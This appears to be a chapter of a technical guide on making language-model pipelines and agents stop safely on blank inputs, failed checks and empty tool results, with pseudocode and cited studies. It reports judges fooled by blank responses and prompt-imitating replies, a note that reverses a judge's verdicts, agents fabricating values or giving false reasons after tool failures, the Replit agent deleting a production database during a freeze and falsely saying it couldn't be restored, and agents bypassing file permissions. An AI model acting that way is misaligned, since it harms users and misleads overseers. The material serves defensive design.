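A judge that decides whether the input is good enough can fail when it receives almost nothing. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe such a failure in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. While they were training a model with another model as its judge, the trained model began to write only a few words, such as "Solution", and the judge kept marking them correct.

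They then gave a range of judges a question, the correct answer, and a response that was a single blank space, and asked whether the response matched the correct answer. The table shows how often some of the judges said it did.

| Judge | General questions | Maths questions (MATH) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 76.8% | 92.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 49.7% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o | 9.4% | 29.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.3% | 8.5% |
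| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0% | 57.7% |
| Master-RM-7B, retrained to resist such responses | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Claude Sonnet 4 never approved a blank answer on the general questions, so a builder who tested it only on those would have thought it safe. Its 95.0% score on VerifyBench, a benchmark for this kind of judging, would not have revealed the problem either.

Common ways of making a judge more careful didn't work reliably. When Zhao and colleagues had judges reason step by step and take a majority vote of five, the average approval rate for blanks and other near-empty responses fell from 66.8% to 50.9% for Qwen2.5-72B but rose from 12.6% to 40.4% for the smaller Qwen2.5-7B. Removing the question from the prompt helped much more on maths, cutting Qwen2.5-72B's rate from 87.6% to zero on a set of school arithmetic problems. But a judge that checks whether the input is sufficient needs to see the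 question, because sufficiency depends on what is being asked.

Retraining the judges with 20,000 added examples worked best. In each example, the response contained only an opening sentence, such as "To solve the problem, we need to find the mode", and was labelled as wrong. The retrained judges rejected almost all near-empty responses, including blank ones, which weren't among the added examples.

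These judges compared an answer with a known correct one, which is a different task from deciding whether a claim contains enough information. The percentages therefore don't measure how often a sufficiency judge would approve a blank claim, but they are a good reason to test that judge with blank claims.

Self-praise does not work on every judge. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested programs that gave the same reply to every request, using GPT-4 to compare each reply with a real answer. Replies that only praised themselves won less than 1% of the time. A reply that imitated the layout of the judge's own prompt, making it unclear which text to compare, won 86.5% of the time. A customer could cheat in the same way if a pipeline pastes their document into a judge's prompt.

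Evidence on newer judges is thin. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports that one judge had error rates of 31–54% on test items labelled "empty reference". A note addressed to the evaluator also reversed 24–33% of the correct verdicts of one small judge, Kev-4B, and 77.3% of those of another, Qwen3.5-4B. These results suggest that at least some judges from 2026 are still easy to mislead, though they don't repeat the test with blank responses.

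### Code first, then a judge

A pipeline should therefore start with the code checks, which take little compute, and send an input to a model judge only if it passes them. If the insurer relied on a judge alone, and the judge approved blank claims as often as Claude Sonnet 4 approved blank maths answers, 115 of the 200 blank claims each month would lead to a wrong letter.

The judge is useful for the claims that code can't assess. In the earlier example, 8,000 claims a month met the 200-word minimum, and 160 of them led to wrong letters. Suppose 80 of those 160 lacked a fact needed for the decision, the other 7,920 claims were sufficient, and the judge made errors at the rates implied by Joren and colleagues' test. The judge would stop 74 of the 80, saving about $14,400 at $195 for each wrong letter avoided. It would also refuse about 510 sufficient claims, at a cost of about $2,600.

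The judge would still be worth using if far fewer claims lacked a necessary fact. With these costs and error rates, it breaks even at about 14 such claims in 8,000. But its error rates come from 115 short-answer questions, so the insurer would have to measure them on its own claims before relying on the break-even figure.

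## Building the stop and the refusal path

A check for blank claims helps only if it stops the model from running. In the insurer example, the extraction step found no characters, but the retrieval step still searched for matching policy clauses. To enforce a refusal, the builder has to put the check in code before the model call and have it return a result that later steps can't process as a claim.

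### Values and refusals

Programmers often keep one bad file from crashing a program by catching the error and returning an empty string:

```
function extract_text(file):
    try:
        return read_characters(file)
    if that fails:
        log the error
        return ""

text = extract_text(claim.file)
clauses = find_clauses(text)
letter = ask_model(text, clauses)
send(letter)
```

This pipeline fails open because every later step accepts the empty string. The cause also can't be identified from the string, since a blank page and a crashed extraction program both produce it, but a blank page needs a new scan while a crash means extraction should be tried again.

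The version below fails closed. Each step returns either a Value, which holds text, or a Refusal, which holds a reason:

```
function extract_text(file):
    try:
        text = read_characters(file)
    if that fails:
        return Refusal("extraction failed")
    if page_is_blank(file) or text is empty:
        return Refusal("blank page")
    return Value(text)

function draft_letter(claim):
    extracted = extract_text(claim.file)
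    if extracted is a Refusal:
        return extracted
    if count_words(extracted.text) < 200:
        return Refusal("too short")
    clauses = find_clauses(extracted.text)
    reply = ask_model(extracted.text, clauses)
    if reply.status is not "complete":
        return Refusal("no complete letter")
    return Value(reply.letter)

result = draft_letter(claim)
if result is a Value:
    send(result.text)
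else:
    hand_over(claim, result.reason)
```

This code doesn't request a letter from the model if the page is blank. The function `page_is_blank` measures the scan rather than the extracted text, in case the extraction step produces text that isn't on the page. The model's reply includes a status, which gives the model a valid way to decline. The code treats a missing status, or any status other than "complete", as a refusal.

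The last four lines send a letter only if the result is a Value. If someone later adds a third kind of result without updating this code, the claim goes to a clerk instead of the customer. In a language with strict types, the compiler can also reject a program that tries to send a Refusal.

A check that blocks a request only when it finds a problem will also let the request through when it returns no answer. In sample code from OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide to its Agents SDK (a toolkit for building agents), one model checks whether a customer is asking for help with maths homework. The code blocks the request only if the answer is explicitly `true`, so a missing answer would let it through. That does little harm with homework, but a check on insurance claims should test whether the claim is sufficient and let it continue only on an explicit yes.

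### What frameworks do after a failed check

Many builders take their checks from a framework, and frameworks differ in what they do when a check fails. Adobe's *Guardrails* documents checks for ColdFusion, a web application platform. Guardrails AI's *Use on_fail actions* covers a library of checks for model inputs and outputs. Flowable makes software that runs business processes. DSPy, a framework for building language-model pipelines, used to offer two kinds of check, Assert and Suggest.

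| Framework | Results that halt | Results that carry on | Results that ask the model again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe | `fatal`, `failure` | None after a failed check | `failure` with a reprompt message, in some versions |
| Guardrails AI | `exception` | `noop` (the default), `fix` | `reask` |
| DSPy (no longer supported) | Assert, after its retries | Suggest, after its retries | Both |
| Flowable | Throw an error; skip the model call | Log a warning | None listed |

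A Guardrails AI check is a soft guardrail by default. If the builder doesn't choose an action for failures, the library uses `noop`, which logs the failure and returns the text unchanged. In the library's example, a check finds a name and an email address, sets `validation_passed` to false, and returns the text with both still in it. The pipeline stops only if the builder writes code that stops it when that field is false.

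Some of the library's other actions return results that a later step could treat as real values. The `refrain` action withholds unsafe output and, according to Guardrails AI, returns `None` in its place. If a Python program inserts that result into a prompt, the prompt will contain the word "None" where the claim should be. A builder can also write a custom action, but any text it returns becomes the validated output, so a message such as "Claim is blank" could reach the customer as a decision letter.

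Both `failure` and `fatal` stop execution at that check, so both are hard stops in the sense used here, although Adobe describes `failure` as a "soft block" for less serious problems. One of Adobe's samples rejects any message under 10 characters. It measures only what the user typed, so "Please assess my claim" would pass with a blank scan attached. The insurer would need to run its own check on the extracted text.

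*DSPy Assertions* (2023) introduced Assert for conditions that a pipeline must meet and Suggest for desirable ones. Both are now mostly of historical interest. They made the model retry when a condition wasn't met. If the retries ran out, Assert stopped the pipeline, while Suggest let the next step run. DSPy's *Output Refinement* names two replacements, BestOfN and Refine, which try up to a set number of times to reach a target score. Anyone replacing an old Assert with one of these should test what it returns when every attempt scores too low.

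Flowable's option to skip the model call is the closest of these to a typed refusal because it also sets a flag and records a reason, but the next step still has to check the flag.

A stop can also come too late. Input checks in OpenAI's Agents SDK run alongside the model by default. This saves time, but the model may already have used a tool, such as one that sends email, before a failed check cancels the run. In blocking mode, the check finishes before the agent starts. OpenAI recommends this mode when starting the agent would be too costly or risky, as in the insurer's pipeline.

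The SDK also runs input checks only for the first agent in a chain and output checks only for the agent that writes the final answer. If the first agent passes an empty summary to a second, neither check covers it. OpenAI advises builders to put validation next to the tool that has the side effect, which for the insurer is the tool that sends the letter.

### Letting code overrule the model

Some checks need a model's judgement, but code can still override the model's verdict. In *Post-LLM guardrail with hard-rule overrides*, a recipe from the workflow software company Temporal, a model classifies users' posts as "safe", "review" or "block". Code then searches each post for email addresses, phone numbers and banned words, and changes the verdict to "block" if it finds any.

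In Temporal's example, the model rates a post with an email address as safe because the post seems promotional but harmless. The code blocks the post and stores the model's reasoning with the new verdict, so a reviewer can see that the code overrode the model. The rules can only make a verdict stricter. At the insurer, a similar rule could refuse any claim without a date of damage, even if a model judge had rated it sufficient.

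This design doesn't correct false refusals, because the code never overturns a "block". The rules also run after the model, so the insurer would pay for a model call on every blank claim. The rules are better suited to facts available only from the model's output.

Gorski, Liu and Wang (2026) tested *TopoPilot*, a system that turns plain-language requests into scientific visualisations. Its code prevents some steps from running until the user has supplied the necessary information, and rejects invalid settings and impossible sequences of steps. A second model must approve the plan before anything runs. The researchers ran 1,000 simulated conversations in each of four configurations, and a fifth of the conversations involved requests that the system couldn't fulfil.

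| Model | Safeguards | Impossible requests handled correctly | Possible requests completed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | On | 90.5% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Off | 0.0% | 38.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | On | 100.0% | 98.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Off | 0.5% | 40.6% |

Without the safeguards, the models usually answered an impossible request with a different picture from the one requested. On possible requests, their most common mistake was failing to ask for missing information. The safeguards improved both results, so in this test stricter stops didn't reduce useful work.

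The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from code, because Gorski and colleagues switched off the code checks, the second model and some of the prompt instructions together. The instructions include a list of what TopoPilot can do and an order not to attempt anything else, which may account for much of the improvement on impossible requests. Some of the code checks also rely on the model to set a field to "true" to confirm that it has asked the user a required question. A model could set that field without asking, which is one reason the second model reviews the conversation.

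### A diagnosis pipeline with an abstention field

*CausalOdyssey* (Chen, 2026) describes a pipeline that helps doctors diagnose rare diseases and lets every model step formally abstain. Ordinary code compares a patient's symptoms with a database and picks 30 candidate diseases. Four agents, all using Google's Gemma 4 26B, then work in sequence. The Diagnostician reranks the candidates, the Verifier assesses the top one, the Interrogator proposes a finding to check next, and the Narrator writes a summary.

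Each agent's output has a true-or-false field called `abstained` and a field for the reason, and later agents must respect an abstention. If an agent abstains, the code also caps the system's confidence in its top diagnosis at 70%, but the diagnosis still reaches the doctor. The `abstained` field is false by default, so an output that omits it counts as an answer. Making it true by default would be closer to Saltzer and Schroeder's rule of permission.

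The field is useful only if the rule that sets it is sound. The Interrogator abstained for one of 1,122 patients. In a separate test, Chen hid two of each patient's recorded symptoms and counted how often the Interrogator asked about one of them. It did so 0.6% of the time, while picking at random from the known symptoms of the top-ranked disease succeeded 1.2% of the time. Both rates are low partly because the test treats any unrecorded symptom as absent. Even so, an agent that does no better than random picking should probably abstain more than once in 1,122 cases.

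Chen also found that Gemma 4 fails silently when a request omits `think=false`. The model can write out its reasoning before it answers, and without this setting, the software that runs the model puts the reasoning in a separate field and returns an empty response. Chen noticed the problem early in development and now includes the setting in every call. A builder should also have code reject any empty response, because a later software update could cause one for a different reason.

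If the Diagnostician's call fails, the pipeline falls back on the code's own ranking. By the definitions used here, the Diagnostician's step fails closed, because the pipeline withholds that step's output, but the pipeline as a whole carries on. The fallback is less accurate. The code's ranking put the right disease first for 22.7% of patients, compared with 35.3% after the Diagnostician reranked it. The pipeline fails open if the doctor sees the fallback list without a label such as "ranked without the model", because nothing then shows that the step failed. Chen doesn't report how often the pipeline used the fallback.

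This fallback is reasonable because the patient's symptoms arrived and only the model failed. If the symptoms were missing, no ranking method could diagnose the patient. Likewise, if the insurer's drafting model is unavailable, the pipeline can send a standard letter confirming that the claim was received, but no fallback can supply a decision if the page is blank.

The Narrator's fallback is stricter. Code checks that every disease, gene and symptom in its summary appears in the pipeline's records. If the summary fails twice, the pipeline replaces the whole text with a template filled from those records. Only 24.9% of patients got a summary written by the model, and the other 75.1% got the template. Chen attributes this to the strict check and to Gemma's tendency to invent plausible citations. The pipeline withheld the invented text, but when so few summaries pass, a builder might save time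 by using the template for everyone.

### How retries undo a stop

Many pipelines respond to a failed check by asking the model again. This makes sense when the first answer had a formatting error, but when the input is missing, each retry gives the model another chance to invent something.

The insurer's model refuses a blank claim 60% of the time. Suppose the pipeline treats a refusal as a failed draft and tries again, and each attempt has the same chance of refusal. The model refuses all n attempts with probability 0.6ⁿ, so the pipeline produces a wrong letter with probability 1 − 0.6ⁿ.

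| Attempts allowed | Chance of a wrong letter | Wrong letters from 200 blank claims |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 80 |
| 2 | 64% | 128 |
| 3 | 78% | 157 |
| 5 | 92% | 184 |

With five attempts, the instruction to refuse prevents only 16 of the 200 wrong letters. The monthly cost rises from $16,600 to about $37,000, close to the $40,000 it would be with no guardrail.

The retry message can make this worse. One of Adobe's sample checks rejects any answer containing "not sure", "maybe" or similar phrases, and can send the model the message "Provide a definitive answer based on the available data." If the page is blank and the model correctly answers that it is not sure what the claim says, this check would reject the answer and could prompt the model to invent one. Whether Adobe's software sends the retry message depends on the version.

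A time limit can also let a bad draft through. *Compliance-Scored Best-of-N Guardrail Orchestration for Multimodal Document Generation in Payments Dispute Defense* (Agaram Sundar and Morabia, 2026) describes a system at eBay that writes summaries for payment disputes. The system generates several drafts at a time, scores each one, and stops when a draft reaches a threshold. According to the text, drafts below the threshold go to human review. But in the published pseudocode, the loop returns the best draft when time runs out, even if it is below the threshold. A builder who copied the pseudocode would need to add a check after the loop that returns a refusal if the best score is too low.

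The score is a weighted average of several checks, so strong results on some can make up for a failure on another. With ten equally weighted checks, for example, a draft that cites no evidence but passes the other nine would score 90%. Any check that the pipeline must never fail, such as whether the evidence exists, should be a separate hard stop. According to Agaram Sundar and Morabia, a typical run takes five attempts within a 20-second limit and reaches 91% compliance. They don't report how often the system fell back on a person.

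A retry is useful only if there is a good reason to expect a different result. Temporal's recipe allows three attempts in total and retries temporary problems, such as an overloaded service. It doesn't retry errors that will recur, such as a request for a model that no longer exists. A blank page belongs with the permanent errors because it will still be blank on the next attempt.

### What happens after the stop

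The reason in each Refusal tells the pipeline what to do next. The insurer might use these rules:

| Reason | Automatic retry | Message to the customer | Who acts next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank page | None | The page is blank; please scan the other side | Customer, then a clerk after three days |
| Extraction failed | Two more attempts, a few minutes apart | None unless the delay exceeds a day | Clerk, if all attempts fail |
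| Too short | None | A member of staff is reviewing the claim | Clerk |
| No complete letter | None | A question about the missing fact, if the model named one | Clerk |

The message should confirm that the claim arrived, describe the problem and give the customer one thing to do. For a blank page, it could read: "We received your file on 4 May, but the page is blank. Please turn the form over and scan it again. Your claim keeps its original date." The builder should write these messages in advance, because a model asked to explain the problem might invent a detail about the claim or write a vague apology that the customer could read as a rejection.

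Some refusals need a person to resolve them. OpenAI's SDK can pause a run before a sensitive action, save its state, and resume from the same point once somebody approves or rejects the action. The insurer could use a similar pause to let a clerk type in the text of a faint scan. The pipeline would then repeat its checks and draft the letter. The clerk should see the original scan and the reason for the stop. If the only choice is a button marked "approve", a busy clerk may press it without supplying the missing text.

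The approval has to come from a person. OpenAI's short code sample approves every pending action automatically, presumably to keep the demonstration simple. If someone copied it unchanged into a pipeline, it would record approvals that nobody gave. Temporal's recipe can return a "review" verdict but leaves the builder to add the human review.

Clerks also need enough time for the work. The insurer's 200-word minimum stops 1,800 readable claims a month, and blank ones bring the total to 2,000, or about 100 each working day. If nobody is responsible for that queue, the stopped claims are lost. A deadline helps, such as a rule that alerts a manager when a claim has waited for two days.

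The pipeline should log the stop as a refusal, separately from successes and crashes. The eBay system records the number of attempts, the time taken, the score, the reasons for rejection, any fallback and the version of the settings. The insurer could add the claim number, the measurement that triggered the stop (such as "0 words, minimum 200"), the message it sent and the clerk who took over. A manager can then trace a complaint to one check and see whether somebody had recently changed its threshold.

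### Adding a second layer

The earlier comparison of costs assumed that the insurer's code check catches every blank claim. Suppose instead that it catches 99%. Of 200 blank claims a month, two reach the model. If the model refuses 60% of these, as it does with blank claims generally, it writes an average of 0.8 wrong letters:

200 × 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.8

| Design | Wrong letters | Claims handled by hand | Monthly cost |
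|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 80 | 120 | $16,600 |
| Code check only | 2 | 198 | $1,390 |
| Both, with independent failures | 0.8 | 199.2 | $1,156 |

The code check accounts for nearly all of the saving. Adding the instruction saves another $234 a month on blank claims, but wrongly refusing just 47 more of the insurer's 9,800 readable claims (about 0.5%), at $5 each, would cancel that.

The figure of 0.8 also depends on the model being as likely to refuse blank claims that the code missed as any other blank claims. That could be true if the code missed them for an unrelated reason, such as 1% of claims arriving through an old web form that bypasses the check. The model would then still see an empty heading and refuse 60% of the time.

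This is unlikely to be true of the pseudocode above. A blank claim can pass all the checks only if the page test misses it and the extraction step then invents at least 200 words. The drafting model then receives a plausible claim and has no reason to refuse, so the two missed claims probably produce two wrong letters.

Failures also tend to come in groups. Suppose 60 of the month's blank claims come from a new scanning app that adds a grey background, which the page test counts as ink. The extraction model then writes a fluent claim for each. Together with 1% of the other 140, this results in about 61 wrong letters, which cost the insurer $12,300. This could happen even if the check had caught 99% of blank claims over the previous year.

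Two layers are more useful when they examine different evidence. In Chen's pipeline, the Verifier and the Diagnostician use the same model, so they may share blind spots, and Chen hasn't tested whether a different model would do better. But the Verifier also receives a list of missing and unexpected symptoms that code compiles. The top diagnosis was right in 51.4% of the cases the Verifier confirmed and 12.1% of those it refuted. When Chen applied fixed rules to the list without the model, the figures were 52.7% and 27.5%, so the model's judgement added something to the rules.

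The insurer's second check could compare the claim number on the page with the number in the customer's account. An extraction model that invents a burst pipe is unlikely to produce the right claim number unless the number appears in its prompt.

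## Agents that receive empty results or errors from their tools

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a database search or a command that moves files. The model writes a request, software carries it out, and the result goes into the prompt for the model's next turn. Each result is a new input that can be missing or damaged, and it arrives after the pipeline has checked the original document.

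A wrong inference can also do more harm in an agent than in the insurer's pipeline, where it ends up in a letter. An agent can act on the inference by creating or deleting records, and its later steps then read the changed data.

### Four results that can look the same

Suppose the insurer has an agent that opens new claims. Before opening one for Maria Silva, the agent searches the customer database for her name, and the tool returns `[]`, an empty list. At least four events could have produced that list.

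| What happened | What the agent can conclude | Sensible next step |
|---|---|---|
| The search worked and no record matched | She has no record in the data searched | Create a record |
| The query failed, for example by timing out | Nothing | Search again |
| The agent's account lacks permission to see her record | Nothing | Ask a person for access |
| The reply stopped before it reached her record | She isn't in the part that arrived | Fetch the rest |

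Often the tool's own code catches an error and returns an empty list instead. Some databases also omit rows that an account isn't allowed to see, without reporting an error. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of a collection of scientific tools, gives the example of a service that returns only the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, which the agent then reports as "the records". A tool that searched only those 1,000 for Silva would probably find nothing.

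Even a small fault rate can make most empty results wrong. Suppose an agent looks up 10,000 customers, 1% of whom have no record, and 2% of searches fail silently, returning an empty result instead of an error. The agent will get empty results for the 100 new customers and for 198 of the 9,900 existing ones. If it creates a record after every empty result, about two-thirds of the records it creates will be duplicates.

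A misleading empty result does more harm when the agent deletes data because of it. An agent that is reorganising a database might count the rows in a table of old claims, get zero because its account doesn't have permission to read them, and delete the table to rebuild it, which would have done little harm if the table really had been empty.

### Tests with broken tools

OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5, which includes the missing-image test, also reports a test of browsing with broken tools. Answers were deceptive in 61% of o3's responses and 11% of GPT-5's. On coding tasks with an obstacle that the model couldn't remove, such as missing network access, the rate was 47% for o3 and 17% for GPT-5. GPT-5's training had included impossible tasks, and for some of them OpenAI disabled a tool that the model needed, such as web browsing, or made it return error codes.

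An error code is visible to the model, so the 11% figure may not hold for a tool that reports success but returns nothing useful. Later researchers tested that case separately.

For *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,024 requests for exact values, such as an account balance, held in invented company systems. The model had to call a tool, which always returned something unusable. The main results cover the 688 requests that asked for something the tool was supposed to provide. A response counted as dishonest if it stated a value that the tool's output couldn't support or gave a false reason for declining, such as a made-up policy.

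With a prompt that told Gemini 2.5 Flash to base its answer on the tool's result, 14.1% of responses were dishonest. Nearly all of the variation depended on what the tool returned:

| What the tool returned | Reported status | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|---|
| A placeholder marked as redacted | OK | 45.3% |
| Corrupted text | OK | 23.3% |
| Outdated information | OK | 18.6% |
| A reply without the needed field | OK | 14.0% |
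| No data | OK | 8.1% |
| A reply cut off before the value | OK | 3.5% |
| A server error or a timeout | Error | 0.0% |

The redacted placeholder, a permission problem presented as a success, produced the worst result. Some of these responses may have done little harm, since Sethi and colleagues also counted a response as a fabrication if it repeated the corrupted text as the answer. A person would notice that a balance of "#Zx!!" is wrong, but a later step in a pipeline might not detect it. The judge was a larger model from the same family as Gemini 2.5 Flash, and one person checked only 30 of its labels.

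The truncated replies look safe in this test because the requested value was visibly absent. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, tested a less visible kind of truncation. They gave four agents 30 tasks that needed several tool calls on real files, databases and a local web server, and introduced nine types of fault. Each task had another route to the right answer. In one case, an agent received only half the rows of a sales table, which still added up to a plausible total, and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750.

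Across 2,100 runs with faults, the agents gave wrong or unsupported answers 17.3% of the time. The rate was 38.3% in the 324 runs where a tool was meant to return only part of its data. That figure is probably too low, because the fault never took effect in 101 of those runs. If all the bad answers came from the other 223, the rate in those runs was 56%.

Kaynar and colleagues then kept the task and the point of failure the same and changed only what the tool returned:

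| Result | Correct answer | Wrong or unsupported answer | Reported the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading part of the data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| Valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| Message that the data was unavailable | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

This is stronger evidence than a comparison of different faults on different tasks. It also shows that a clear error message doesn't prevent every bad answer, although Sethi and colleagues' rates of zero might suggest that it does. The choice of models explains some of the difference. After an explicit denial, DeepSeek-V4 never fabricated an answer, while the small Llama-3.1-8B did in 33% of runs. Kaynar and colleagues also used longer tasks and counted any wrong value, which would include an arithmetic mistake made after a successful workaround.

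A third study, *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), ran 1,920 trials with six models. The agents reported a problem in 91.3% of trials when a tool returned an error, compared with 58.8% when the tool returned a wrong value in the right format. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials that had none, so in some of the 58.8% they may have reported a problem without detecting the wrong value.

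All three studies measure what agents notice or report. In the first two, an agent that wrongly reports "no customer found" would get the same grade as one that goes on to create a duplicate customer record, so these percentages don't measure how often an empty result leads to a harmful write.

### Instructions and checks on the answer

Kaynar and colleagues added an instruction telling agents to say when data is unavailable and never invent a value. Bad answers after a permission error fell from 15% to 6%, but when tools returned partial data, they went from 38% to 40%. The instruction can't help an agent that sees no sign of missing rows.

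A more specific instruction worked better in Sethi and colleagues' test, reducing dishonest responses from 14.1% to 0.87%. It required the model to write `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED` before its answer, and listed the kinds of result that count as failed. The rate was 6.5% with an instruction to verify the result that gave the model no named way to report failure.

Code can read the status line and stop the run. It should treat a missing line as a failure, because nearly half of the responses that left it out were fabrications. But every tool result in the test was unusable, so the test doesn't measure how often the model would write `FAILED` about a good one. The method also depends on the results being visibly damaged. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, where the wrong values looked normal, a prompt asking for a check after each call didn't close the gap.

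Checking the final answer against the tool results can also miss incomplete data. Kaynar and colleagues built a monitor that uses code to check whether the values in an answer appear in the tool results, and a second model to guide the agent after errors. Across all faults, the monitor cut bad answers from 17.3% to 10.8% and raised correct ones from 45.6% to 56.3%. With partial data, bad answers fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In 224 of the 324 runs, the monitor never acted because no error had triggered it. A total computed from half the rows is also consistent with the rows the tool returned.

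### The Replit database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from the coding platform Replit. According to SaaStr, the agent deleted a production database with 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles. The deletion happened during a freeze on changes, after Lemkin had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters.

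Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion in a July 20 post, which NDTV reproduces, and wrote that it "should never be possible". heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that Replit was then using one database for preview, testing and production, so a command meant for a test could reach live records.

The cause is much less certain. SaaStr says the agent "panicked" after seeing empty database queries, which would make this a clear case of acting on an empty result. But Gizmodo traces that explanation to screenshots of Lemkin's conversation with the agent. A model's explanation of its own action is ordinary output, and it can be plausible but wrong about what produced the command.

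The agent had already told Lemkin, falsely, that nobody could restore the database. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described a rollback that covers database changes. Lemkin tried the rollback and recovered his data.

A database log would be better evidence, because it could show whether queries came back empty just before the deletion. That would establish the order of events, but to test whether the empty results caused the deletion, someone would have to rerun the agent many times from the same point, with and without those results, and compare how often it deleted anything.

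### The missing Gemini folder

The second incident, also in July 2025, involved Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent for working with files. *Incident 1178* in the AI Incident Database records a report by Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, who also posted an account on a programmers' forum, titled *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*.

Gupta had asked the agent to rename a folder and move its contents into a new one. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the agent's command to create the new folder failed, but the agent carried on as if the folder existed. It then moved the files one by one. Since there was no folder, the computer used the folder's name as a file name, and each file overwrote the one before, so that only the last survived, according to Slashdot.

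Afterwards, the agent wrote that the command to create the folder "likely failed silently". This seems to be a guess, but the overwriting independently supports it, because files moved into a real folder would have kept their own names. The database's entry also links to what it calls a purported record of the full session. A record of the commands and the computer's replies is stronger evidence than the agent's apology, but this one comes from the user who reported the loss.

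Listing the destination folder before the first move would have revealed the problem. Moving one file and checking where it went would also have revealed it, and would have put only that file at risk.

### A status separate from the content

The first design rule is that a tool should return a status as well as its data, in the same way that the insurer's drafting code returns a Refusal with a reason. A customer search could work like this:

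```
function find_customer(name):
    try:
        reply = search_database(name)
    if access is refused:
        return Result("denied")
    if the search fails:
        return Result("failed")
    if reply is incomplete:
        return Result("partial", reply.rows)
    if reply.rows is empty:
        return Result("none")
    return Result("found", reply.rows)
```

With this design, the 198 silent failures in the earlier example would arrive as "failed", and only the 100 new customers would produce "none". Sethi and colleagues suggest converting hidden failures into reported ones this way but haven't tested it. Their results and the payload experiment by Kaynar and colleagues give good reason to expect an improvement.

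*Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) surveyed the software that runs models and the gateways that pass requests to them, and found none that rewrites or annotates failed tool results, so the builder has to write that code.

A tool can't report a fault it can't detect, such as when a database hides rows without returning an error. One remedy is to add a control record for an invented customer, which every search account should be able to read. If a search for that customer also returns nothing, the tool should report that the original search failed, not that it found no results. This detects a broken connection or an account that can't read any rows, but not an account that can read the control record but not the record being sought. To detect truncated data, the tool can compare the number of rows it received with a count from the database.

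### Confirmation before irreversible actions

An agent should take an irreversible action only after a successful check shows that the necessary conditions hold. The absence of an error or a record isn't enough. This applies Saltzer and Schroeder's rule of permission to writes.

| Action | What code should confirm first |
|---|---|
| Create a customer record | The search returned "none", and the policy number isn't already in use |
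| Move files | The destination exists and is a folder |
| Delete a table | The database is a test copy, or a person has approved the deletion; a recent backup exists |
| Send a payment | The claim is approved and no payment for it exists |

These checks belong inside the tool that makes the change. Lemkin's eleven warnings were instructions, so they worked only if the model followed them. If the agent's database account has no permission to delete tables, the deletion fails whatever the model writes. This protection works even if no one knows why Replit's agent acted as it did. Replit responded by separating development databases from production ones.

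Backups can make some irreversible actions reversible, though they can't recall a payment or an email. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* describes snapshots that now include connected databases as well as code and files. The builder should test the restore procedure in advance and give staff written instructions for it, since an agent may describe it wrongly.

Human approval works only if people leave it switched on. Fortune (2026) reports that users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can make it ask before certain actions, but some let it act alone, partly to save time. Requiring approval only for the few irreversible actions would interrupt people less.

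### When repeated empty results should end the run

An agent that gets an empty result often searches again with another spelling or a broader query. A few attempts are reasonable, but if the cause is an expired login, the agent learns nothing more from further empty results.

Several empty results in a row for unrelated records are a stronger warning of an outage than a single one. If 1% of the insurer's customers have no record, the chance that three in a row all lack one is about one in a million, so an outage is far more likely. Code should count consecutive empty results, end the run when they reach a set limit, and pass the case to a person with the searches and their statuses attached. The limit should depend on how often searches normally come back empty. An agent that checks names against a fraud list should find nothing nearly every time, so it would instead need to search for a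 control record that is known to be on the list.

### Retrying reads and stopping before writes

One objection to these rules is that they would make agents give up too soon, when agents are useful because they recover from errors. The evidence partly supports this. In Kaynar and colleagues' tests, agents still reached the correct answer in 60.0% of runs with a timeout and 58.3% of those with a network error. Each retry of a temporary fault had a 50% chance of working, so the chance that at least one would work was 75% with two retries and 87.5% with three.

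Retrying a read is usually harmless, because it changes nothing. The monitor's instructions recommend one or two retries for a timeout or a locked database, one for malformed or partial data, and none when permission is denied. After a denial, the agent can still look for another source it is allowed to use.

If a request to create a claim times out, the database may have created the claim and only the confirmation may have been lost. *Same Error, Different Recovery* notes that blindly retrying such requests can duplicate writes. Before retrying, the agent should check whether the claim is already in the database. The tool can also attach a unique number to the request, so that the database rejects a second copy.

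An agent can recover from an error by bypassing a restriction it should have respected. When Kaynar and colleagues let agents change the permissions on files they couldn't open, DeepSeek-V4's success rate on those tasks rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. Changing the permissions counted as a correct recovery in the experiment, but at the insurer it could give the agent access to medical records that somebody had deliberately restricted.

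Suppose a duplicate customer record costs $40 to find and merge, and passing a case to a clerk costs $5. Under the cost rule, the agent should create a record only if the chance of a duplicate is below 12.5%, and otherwise stop and pass the case on. After one empty result from the tool that reports no status, the chance is 66%. If the faults are brief and independent, a second search cuts the number of existing customers who appear missing from 198 to about four and the chance of a duplicate to about 4%, so creating the record is cheaper. If the fault is an expired login, the second search fails too and the chance stays at 66%.

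An agent that can't rule out a failed search can still save the new customer's details as a draft outside the live database. A clerk or a later run can then create the record once the search is working.

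## Choosing what happens when a check itself fails

When a check times out, crashes or returns something unreadable, the pipeline has no verdict on the claim. Treating the failure as a refusal could send a customer a message about a blank page that isn't blank. Treating it as a pass would let blank claims through until somebody repairs the check. The code therefore needs a third result:

```
function check_claim(file):
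    try for up to 5 seconds:
        verdict = run_blank_check(file)
    if that times out or crashes:
        return "unavailable"
    if verdict is "has text":
        return "pass"
    if verdict is "blank":
        return "refuse"
    return "unavailable"
```

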